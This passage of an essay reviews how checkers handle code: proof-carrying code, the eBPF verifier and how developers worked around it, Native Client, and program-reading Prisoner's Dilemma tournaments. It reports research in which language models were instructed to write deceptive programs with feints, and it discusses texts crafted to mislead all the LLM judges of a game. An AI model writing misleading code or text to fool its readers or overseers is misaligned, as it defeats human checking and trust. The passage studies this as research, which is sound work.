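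2. The author proves the statement and attaches the proof to the machine code.
3. The kernel runs the same procedure on the code it received.
4. The kernel checks that the attached proof proves the resulting statement. If it does, the program runs without any further checks. If not, the kernel refuses it.

In one example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Necula and Lee wrote a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data when this is allowed. The proof must show that, whatever the memory contains, the program reads only those two words and writes to the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel's checker, about five pages of C code, validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

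The kernel computes the statement to be proved from the code it is about to run, so nobody can prove one program safe and then submit another. If somebody alters the code or the proof and the proof remains valid for the code, the program is still safe.

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, which are programs that decide which network messages an application receives. They used a workstation with a 175 MHz processor.

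| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Generating one took 5 to 10 seconds, although the theorem prover, which Necula and Lee call a toy, sometimes needed a programmer to supply a fact about arithmetic. The filters ran about ten times faster than interpreted ones and about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into the machine code. The TCP filter saved enough time to make up for checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with interpretation, and after 28,000 compared with inserted checks. On the busy network they measured, those packets took about one second and half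 a minute to arrive, respectively.

Necula and Lee did not have to simplify their filters to prove them safe, even though they had optimized them by hand in assembly language. But the filters contained no loops. For a checksum routine with a loop, they had to write the loop invariant by hand, which is a statement that holds each time the loop repeats. They call this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. A programmer who can't find a proof can also add run-time checks, which make the program easier to prove safe but slower to run. Necula and Lee never needed to, but they had designed the checker themselves and their longest filter had 47 instructions. Other programmers with larger programs might have had more trouble.

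### What the eBPF verifier has to establish

Linux applies a strict check on a much larger scale in eBPF, a system that lets people run their own programs inside the kernel for networking, security and monitoring. Its verifier examines each program before it loads. Programs normally come with no proof, so the verifier has to establish safety from the code alone. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, programs must finish within a reasonable time, avoid reading arbitrary or uninitialized memory, stay inside the packet they are processing, and release any lock they hold.

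According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first rejects programs with a faulty structure, such as unreachable instructions. It then simulates the instructions along the possible paths and records whether each register holds a pointer or a number, and the number's range. If a number between 10 and 30 reaches the test "greater than 20", the verifier examines one path with the range 21 to 30 and another with 10 to 20. It skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case at the same point in the program.

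The verifier gives up after examining one million instructions, a limit that serves as the proof budget k. It counts instructions along all paths, so a loop of 20 instructions that runs 100 times uses up a few thousand. Before version 5.2 of the kernel, the limit was 128,000, and no program could be longer than 4,096 instructions. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) explains that the 4,096 limit still applies to users without special privileges.

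A program can be safe and well within these limits and still fail. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example that stores two records, one behind the other, in a buffer of 800 bytes. In simplified form:

```
usize = get_stack(buffer, 800)                   # writes at most 800 bytes
if usize < 0: return
ksize = get_stack(buffer + usize, 800 - usize)   # uses the space that is left
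```

The second write starts at position usize and is at most 800 − usize bytes long, so it never goes past byte 800. But the verifier tracks a separate range for each number. Both the start and the length lie between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600. It rejects the program, as it would one that really overran the buffer. The author could get the program accepted by giving each record a fixed 400 bytes, but this would waste space whenever one record is short and the other long.

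### How programmers responded to rejections

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of popular eBPF projects for changes that programmers made to satisfy the verifier. They found 72 and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. The next table shows what the programmers did. Its counts total 74, probably because Jia and colleagues also discuss two problems from research projects.

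| Change | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split up or simplified a program that exceeded a limit | 27 |
| Steered the compiler toward code that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rewrote code so that the verifier could keep track of values | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Wrote a new version of a standard function | 1 |

These programmers responded to refusal as the incentive argument predicts, by making safe programs analyzable, but they did so for this particular verifier, and the code was often harder for people to read. BMC, which speeds up the data cache Memcached, needed two programs in principle. Its developers wrote seven to stay within the verifier's limits, and these hand control to one another and pass data through shared storage. In the networking software Cilium, the compiler copied a pointer in a way that made the verifier treat it as a plain number, so the developers replaced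 a line of C with a fragment of assembly language that the compiler leaves alone. Another change in Cilium made the code plainer by replacing a jump between two branches with a separate function call in each.

Compilers are part of the difficulty because they optimize for speed, while the verifier expects certain patterns. According to Jia and colleagues, many eBPF programs pass only if compiled at one particular optimization level. *SafeBPF* (2024) mentions a proposal to build the verifier into the compiler, but notes that such a compiler would be hard to maintain because eBPF changes so quickly.

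The refusals also led the kernel's developers to change the verifier. It used to reject every program with a loop, so compilers wrote out each repetition in full. Since Linux 5.3, it has accepted loops if it can follow them to the end. The developers want people to use eBPF, so rejecting safe programs hurts them too.

When a program is split, the verifier still checks every piece, but each piece has its own budget. Other responses move work outside the verifier's reach. BMC's developers had to limit the size of the data their programs handle, so larger requests go to Memcached itself, an ordinary program that the verifier doesn't check. An administrator can also load a kernel module, which can do anything the kernel can and isn't checked by the verifier either. Jia and colleagues propose a system called Rex, which drops the verifier and accepts only programs in a restricted, safe part of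 the programming language Rust. A timer stops any program that runs too long. Users of Rex have to trust the Rust compiler instead of the verifier.

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports from question sites, code repositories and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections. The program had a bug in 191 of these. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct and the problem was in the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). This 19% is not the innocent failure rate f, because the sample leaves out all the correct programs that passed. The buggy programs also differ from the defectors of the program games, since most of their programmers had simply made a mistake.

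Part of the work of writing analyzable code is finding out why the checker rejected it. Zheng and colleagues found that 47% of the rejections returned the same general error code, and that the most common message covered nine different mistakes. They wrote a tool that uses the verifier's log to find where the verifier lost track of a fact it needed. The language model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt when given the original log, and 38 when given the tool's explanation. A strict checker in a program game could similarly lower c by reporting the step where its proof failed.

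### Attaching proofs to eBPF programs

Since 2025, researchers have been bringing proof-carrying code back to reduce wrongful rejections. Sun's *bpf* (2025), a set of changes proposed to the kernel's developers, keeps the verifier and adds proofs only where the verifier can't show on its own that code is safe. The verifier then writes the missing fact as a formula and sends it to a program outside the kernel, which uses a solver to find a proof. The kernel checks the proof and continues. The solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only the proof checker, which has about 5,000.

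Of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, 403 passed with Sun's method. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in under about three seconds. For the program with the 800-byte buffer, Cai and colleagues give a proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes. Its central step shows that usize + (800 − usize) equals 800. Authors don't have to rewrite such programs, so a better division of labor between author and checker can lower both f and c.

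Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in Sun's proof checker. Some rules allowed false conclusions, and for some proof steps the checker accepted whatever conclusion the user had supplied. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Keel rejected the forged proofs. In a test set of 1,891 proofs, it accepted all the valid ones that Sun's checker had accepted, plus 16 that Sun's had wrongly refused. It was also 1.3 times as fast as Sun's checker. Users still have to trust the verifier to produce the right formula, and the compiler that translates Keel into machine code.

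Two other projects require more from programmers or their tools. *VEP* (2025) lets programmers annotate their source code, and a small checker in the kernel then validates the resulting proof. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, proposes that an untrusted tool find the loop invariants and attach them to the program, so that the kernel only has to check that each invariant holds when the loop starts and that one repetition of the loop preserves it. Fink's prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far, and the results are preliminary. If the approach works more widely, programmers would no longer have to write invariants by hand, as Necula and Lee did.

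### Native Client's rules for readable machine code

Google took another approach with Native Client, which let websites run machine code inside the browser. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) describe the system in *Native Client*. It ran on Intel-type (x86) processors, whose instructions vary in length. Nothing in the bytes marks where an instruction begins, so a processor that starts reading one byte later may find different instructions. A checker could therefore approve a program that looks harmless but jumps into the middle of an instruction and runs code the checker never examined.

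Native Client therefore accepted only machine code that followed certain rules:

- No instruction may cross a 32-byte boundary.
- If the program computes the target of a jump while running, extra instructions must force the jump to land on such a boundary.
- A reader who starts at the beginning and takes one instruction after another must come across every instruction that can run.
- The program may not change its code after the check.

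A validator could check that code follows these rules in a single pass. Google's *NaCl SFI model on x86-64 systems* adds rules for the layout of the file, such as requiring a single block of code at a fixed address.

Programmers met the rules by recompiling with Google's modified compiler, which inserted the padding and extra instructions. In a 2011 report by The Register, computer scientist Greg Morrisett put the slowdown at about 5%. *Google Native Client Sandboxing*, a set of reading notes, quotes average slowdowns for later versions of under 5% on ARM processors and 7% on 64-bit x86 processors.

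Native Client was easy to comply with because it required little of a program. The source code could be as tangled as before, since the validator had to establish only that the program stayed inside its sandbox, and the inserted instructions enforced much of that at run time. Programs reached the operating system through interfaces that Native Client controlled. The original rules did not accommodate programs that generate new machine code as they run, but researchers later extended the system to check such code before it runs. The validator also had flaws at first. The Register mentions that a contest Google held in 2009 turned up some bugs.

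### The Chrome Web Store's ban on obfuscated code

In October 2018, Google announced that the Chrome Web Store would no longer accept browser extensions with obfuscated code. Google said that authors mainly use obfuscation to hide what their code does, which makes it much harder to review. More than 70% of the malicious or rule-breaking extensions that Google blocked contained obfuscated code. Authors could still "minify" their code by removing spaces and shortening names. A similar change barely lowered the accuracy of the best language model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test.

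The 70% figure isn't enough to judge how suspicious obfuscated code is, because that also depends on how many honest authors obfuscate. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 extensions are malicious and 70 of those are obfuscated. If 10% of the 900 honest ones are also obfuscated, an obfuscated extension has a 44% chance (70/160) of being malicious. If only 1% of the honest ones are, the chance is 89% (70/79). The figure also dates from before the ban, so it can't be used to measure the ban's effect.

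Most honest authors could comply easily by leaving out a processing step, and extensions already in the store had 90 days to do so. Authors who wanted to keep their methods secret lost some protection, though Google argued that obfuscation had never protected them well, because the code runs on the user's own computer, and that it slows programs down.

Developers could still get around the ban by submitting a readable extension that downloads more code from a server after the review. When Google announced the ban, it also said it would monitor such extensions more closely, and it later prohibited remotely hosted code in Manifest V3, a new version of its extension rules.

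### How far the comparison carries

In all four systems, the host that runs the code sets the rules, and authors must accept them or run their code elsewhere. The kernel doesn't have to prove anything to the author of an eBPF program, whereas two strict checkers in a program game must each establish what the other will do. Their cooperation therefore depends on Löb's theorem and large budgets. eBPF and Native Client provide no evidence on whether this mutual checking works in practice.

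The hosts also check for safety, not cooperation. A program is safe if it never does certain harmful things, so a program that does nothing passes. An eBPF program could discard every packet it was meant to deliver without breaking any of the verifier's rules. A cooperative program has to do something that benefits the other player, and may have to do it only for some opponents. Safety is also easier to specify in advance, because a host can publish one policy for all authors, while "cooperates with Strict" is a claim about two particular programs.

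An author who wants to run code in the Linux kernel through eBPF can't turn to a more lenient verifier, so the share of strict opponents, q, is in effect 1. Writing analyzable code is then worthwhile whenever getting in is worth more than the added burden. The evidence is therefore mainly about whether authors can write analyzable code without too much burden, and much less about whether they would do so if other partners let obfuscated defectors earn 3 points.

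Most of the programmers in these studies weren't trying to defeat the check. Jia and colleagues point out that eBPF's safety rules guard against programming errors, not attacks, and that Linux has moved away from letting unprivileged users load programs, partly because researchers keep finding flaws in the verifier. People who load eBPF programs today usually control the machine already and would gain little by getting unsafe code past the verifier.

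The 72 changes also come from programmers who succeeded. The counts omit anyone who gave up on the verifier or never tried eBPF because of it, so they probably understate the burden of strict checking.

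## Tournaments between programs that read each other

In a few tournaments, programs have played the Prisoner's Dilemma as equals, each with access to the other's code, unlike the Linux kernel and the programs it checks. The results show how well the programs read each other and whether those that were easy to read finished higher, though nobody designed the tournaments to measure the reward for analyzable code.

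### One game against each opponent

In 2013, the organizer of an online tournament invited people to submit programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each of the 21 entries played one game against each of the others, and had ten seconds to read the opponent's code and return C (cooperate) or D (defect). If a program crashed, ran out of time or returned anything else, the organizer scored it as if it had cooperated and scored its opponent as if it had played against a defector, so that nobody would gain by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail.

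The top three entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, concludes that attempts at analysis failed thoroughly in this tournament. The official results support the claim about the top three, but they come from a single run in which luck mattered a lot. Three unconditional cooperators that behaved identically scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later ran the tournament another 100 times:

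| What the entry did | Official score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Waited nine seconds, then defected, except against unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |
| Ran its opponents, but defected in every official game | 34 | 36.2 |
| Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Defected at random, 50% of the time | 36 | 32.5 |
| Defected at random, 50% of the time | 38 | 32.0 |
| Always cooperated (three entries) | 24 to 28 | 26.1 each |

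On average, the random programs came third, sixth and seventh. The top two programs examined their opponents, so analysis had some use, but it rarely led them to cooperate. The three unconditional cooperators, which were the easiest entries to read, came 16th to 18th.

The program with the highest average score deliberately waited, which made it slow to analyze. An opponent that ran it twice took 18 seconds, exceeded the time limit, and got 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection, while the waiting program still got 1. The penalty rule kept the program from gaining points directly this way, but lowering a rival's score still helped because only the ranking counted.

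Many entrants tried to predict their opponents by running them, which doesn't work well on programs that choose randomly. If an opponent flips a fair coin, a test run gives the wrong prediction half the time. One entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran code.

Checking the text for particular words worked no better. The entry that finished last cooperated with every program that contained the word "quine", including the second program in the table, which defected. Oesterheld tells Filan that, as he remembers it, the winner contained the words that other programs looked for but defected. The official winner played at random, so his description fits the runner-up of the repeated runs better.

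Open code could at least have exposed one entrant's lie. Before the deadline, the entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but submitted one that did the opposite and defected against exactly those programs.

### Programs of at most 240 characters

The prediction-market site Manifold hosted a later tournament with a repeated game, whose rules and results are in *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* Entrants submitted JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each pair of programs played between 1 and 100 rounds with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the organizer averaged the points over the rounds. Programs could read the opponent's code, look at past moves and run other programs. Any program that caused an error or took more than a second to answer was disqualified from the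 whole tournament.

Of 62 submissions, 42 survived. If all of them had always cooperated, each would have scored 84 points, and if all had defected, 42.

| How the program chose | Score |
|---|---|
| Simulated the opponent's next three moves (winner) | 85.5 |
| Used fixed responses to particular entries (second place) | 80.0 |
| Analyzed the opponent's text (fifth place) | 71.3 |
| Cooperated first, then copied the opponent's last move | 66.2 |
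| Always defected | 57.0 |
| Cooperated if the opponent's text contained "r = 1" | 55.0 |
| Cooperated if the opponent's text was longer than 15 characters | 50.1 |
| Cooperated unless the opponent's text contained "Math" | 48.0 |
| Always cooperated | 42.3 |

In this tournament, "r = 1" was the command for cooperating and "Math" usually meant that a program used random numbers. The two word checks are therefore crude versions of a strict and a lenient checker. A defector could pass either one, the first by writing "r = 1" in a comment. Filan, who entered the tournament and came third, says that such checks made little sense on reflection but were better than nothing for people who couldn't fit a smarter analysis into 240 characters. However, both entries did worse than a program that always defected.

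The winning program worked roughly like this:

```
def Winner(opp, history):
    a = opp's move now
    b = opp's next move if I defect now
    c = opp's move after that if I defect again
    if a, b, c == C, D, D:
        return TitForTat(history)
    return D
```

The program cooperated only with opponents that would cooperate and would also punish defection. Like PrudentBot, it exploited unconditional cooperators, but it used simulations instead of proofs. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it ran the opponent against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, instead of against itself. If a simulation crashed, the program cooperated.

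Some entrants tried to prevent simulation. The organizer's function for running other programs left traces, so a program could detect whether it was being simulated. If it was, one entry shut down the whole tournament, which disqualified the program that had simulated it. The winner's author wrote a replacement that left no such traces.

The winning program was a dense line full of Greek letters, which its author submitted privately. The author did not have to write readable code to benefit from others' conditional cooperation, because most opponents based their choices on the program's earlier moves, which they could see in a repeated game. A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so a program could not earn trust this way.

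Readable code also helped competing authors. Each entrant could submit three programs but keep only one private, so later entrants could study the public ones and write a fixed response to each. The fourth-place entry cooperated with tit-for-tat, defected against the other 13 of the first 14 entries, and cooperated with later ones until they defected. Publishing tit-for-tat early did not hurt its author, because the best response to it is to cooperate, whereas the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect.

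Entrants also wrote programs that cooperated only with a particular entry, to help it win. Four such programs supported the winner, though its author says he hadn't arranged this and that the top five would have finished in the same order without any such help.

The organizer changed the penalty for timing out in a second tournament. According to Manifold, a program that did not answer within one second got 0 points for that game and its opponent got 3, whatever the opponent had played. This rule can reward code that is slow to analyze. If a program takes 0.9 seconds to answer, an opponent that simulates it has almost no time left and gives the program 3 points by missing the deadline. One participant reported that the new simulation function regularly timed out on simple programs even with a limit of 200 milliseconds.

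### Language models as authors

People wrote the programs in both tournaments, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi-K2 write them. Two copies of the model each wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy then saw the other's program and the results and wrote a new program. This happened ten times per match. A program could read its current opponent's code while playing. The researchers repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for collecting a coin of their own color and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of that color.

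The researchers told some copies only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to use deception where it helped, for example by writing misleading code. They compared the payoffs and traced where each program used its opponent's text. GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether each program copied its opponent, tried to exploit it or contained a feint, meaning that its main purpose was to mislead.

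The programs used their opponent's code most in the first of the ten versions. Later versions used it much less and mostly responded to past moves. But more than 90% of the later versions showed some link to the opponent's previous program, so reading still mattered. The language model read the opponent's code between matches, and the programs no longer had to.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler, which made them easier to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute the simplicity to the success of simple variants of tit-for-tat, so it isn't evidence that opponents rewarded readability. In the Coin Game, where a program has to plan its path, the programs became more complex.

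Only the copies told to deceive used feints with any frequency, and they did not score much higher than their opponents. All three types scored highest against the cooperative type, which lost a moderate number of points to the other two. In an evolutionary model based on these payoffs, a population of cooperative authors and a population of deceptive authors were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, authors who simply maximized their score took over from every starting point.

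These results suggest that a language model gains little from deception when the victim can read the code and write a new program for the next match. They are weaker evidence about one-shot games, where a single successful deception is enough. GPT-4o also saw each author's description of its strategy, so it could spot feints more easily than an opponent could.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, likewise have a language model read one program and write another in response. Because most learned strategies are neural networks, whose millions of numbers another player cannot interpret, they represent each strategy as source code. In each step, a language model writes a program for one player while the code of all other players stays fixed. The model then revises the program using written feedback about the points it earned and any errors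 that occurred when it ran, before the next player's turn.

Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. Players in these games have largely the same interests, so an author has little to gain from hiding what a program does. The results show that code can help players coordinate when everyone wants to be understood, but the games don't test what happens when someone wants to hide what their program does.

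### Strategies in plain language

In Glass's preprint, each strategy is a short text instead of code, and it tells a player how to treat others. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the recipient or takes them all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the recipient's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides whether the dictator's strategy requires SHARE or TAKE.

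A player who receives v units gets ln(1 + v) points, so extra units are worth less to someone who already has many. If the dictator shares, both players get ln 31, or 3.43 points. If the dictator takes, the dictator gets ln 61, or 4.11 points, and the recipient gets 0. Sharing therefore costs the dictator only 0.68 points but gives the recipient 3.43. Each of the nine strategies plays both roles against every strategy, including its own copy, for a total score of

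```
9 · 4.11  −  0.68 · (shares given)  +  3.43 · (shares received)
```

One share received makes up for about five shares given (3.43/0.68 ≈ 5.07, using unrounded values). The table shows the results.

| Strategy | Shares with | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators that aren't too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
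| Chivalry | those who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | those who seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | those whose copies would cooperate with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | those whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
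| Selfish | no one | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

As in the simulated population of eight programs, conditional cooperators did best. The two strategies easiest to understand, Generous and Selfish, came last, since being readable helps a program only if what other programs read leads them to cooperate with it.

Mirror had more to lose from being misread than from misreading another program. If one more dictator had mistaken Mirror for an exploiter and taken everything, Mirror would have lost 3.43 points and dropped from first place to fourth or lower. If Mirror had mistakenly shared with Selfish, it would have lost 0.68 points and come second. Authors in this game should therefore put more effort into making their own text clear than into judging others accurately.

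The payoffs also determine how well readers have to tell strategies apart. Suppose every dictator shares with those it considers cooperative. Let f be the probability that a dictator misreads a cooperative strategy, and e the probability that it wrongly considers a selfish one cooperative. Writing a cooperative strategy then pays if

```
(1 − f)·3.43 − 0.68  >  e·3.43

which is the same as      1 − f − e  >  0.20
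```

A cooperative strategy's chance of being recognized as cooperative needs to be only 20 percentage points higher than a selfish strategy's chance of being mistaken for cooperative. With 10 units instead of 60, sharing is a relatively larger sacrifice, and the gap has to be 34 points.

Glass had two more models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judge the same 81 decisions. They agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 decisions respectively, and all the disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous for Cooperation coalition. The readings were also consistent with each other. Mirror and Chivalry each need nine predictions about what other strategies would do, and all 18 matched the decisions the model made when it applied those other strategies.

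This consistency is weak evidence about hostile texts, because the strategies were short and clearly written and the rules banned secret signals between entrants. Models that agree can also share the same mistake. The judge made every decision directly from the published text, so entrants could not publish one strategy and follow another, as an organization could.

### Judgment instead of proof

With a strict checker, making code a little clearer gains an author nothing unless it brings the proof within the budget. With a language model as the reader, every small improvement in readability helps. In Glass's game, lowering the chance of a misreading from 10% to 5% for each of the seven conditional readers is worth 1.2 points, a little less than the loss from giving two shares by mistake.

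How readable a program is also depends on the reader's effort. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, asking the model Mistral Small to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 40% to 80% on the same programs. Programs that use random numbers were harder for the models to classify than deterministic ones.

Rewording a text rarely changes how a language model understands it, so two authors can cooperate without agreeing on a wording. Glass says that proofs, by contrast, fail when programs behave the same but are written differently. That is true of ExactCopy but not of strict checkers. Language models have a larger advantage with programs for which nobody knows a short proof. For example, Grudge cooperates with everybody except Lenient, and a capable model could probably predict this from Grudge's few lines without settling an open question in logic.

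The judge in Glass's game had to answer SHARE or TAKE and could not answer "unknown". All 281 recorded judgments contain one of the two. Where a proof search would have failed, the model guessed. The code of Strict and Lenient specifies what they do when analysis fails, but here the default depends on the model's tendencies, which an author can't look up. Those tendencies also decide the outcome when two copies of Mirror meet. Each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with their texts. For proofs, Löb's theorem determines the outcome. Here the model chose SHARE, as did the other two models, but nothing in the strategies guarantees this.

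An author who relies on language models could bring back the "unknown" verdict by asking several models and refusing to cooperate when they disagree. In Glass's tournament, this rule would have led to refusal in 5 of 81 decisions (about 6%), where the three models disagreed. It would reward authors whose texts every model reads the same way. But it would not catch a text that misleads all the models, and such a text would earn its author more than honest cooperation, as any wrongful certification does.
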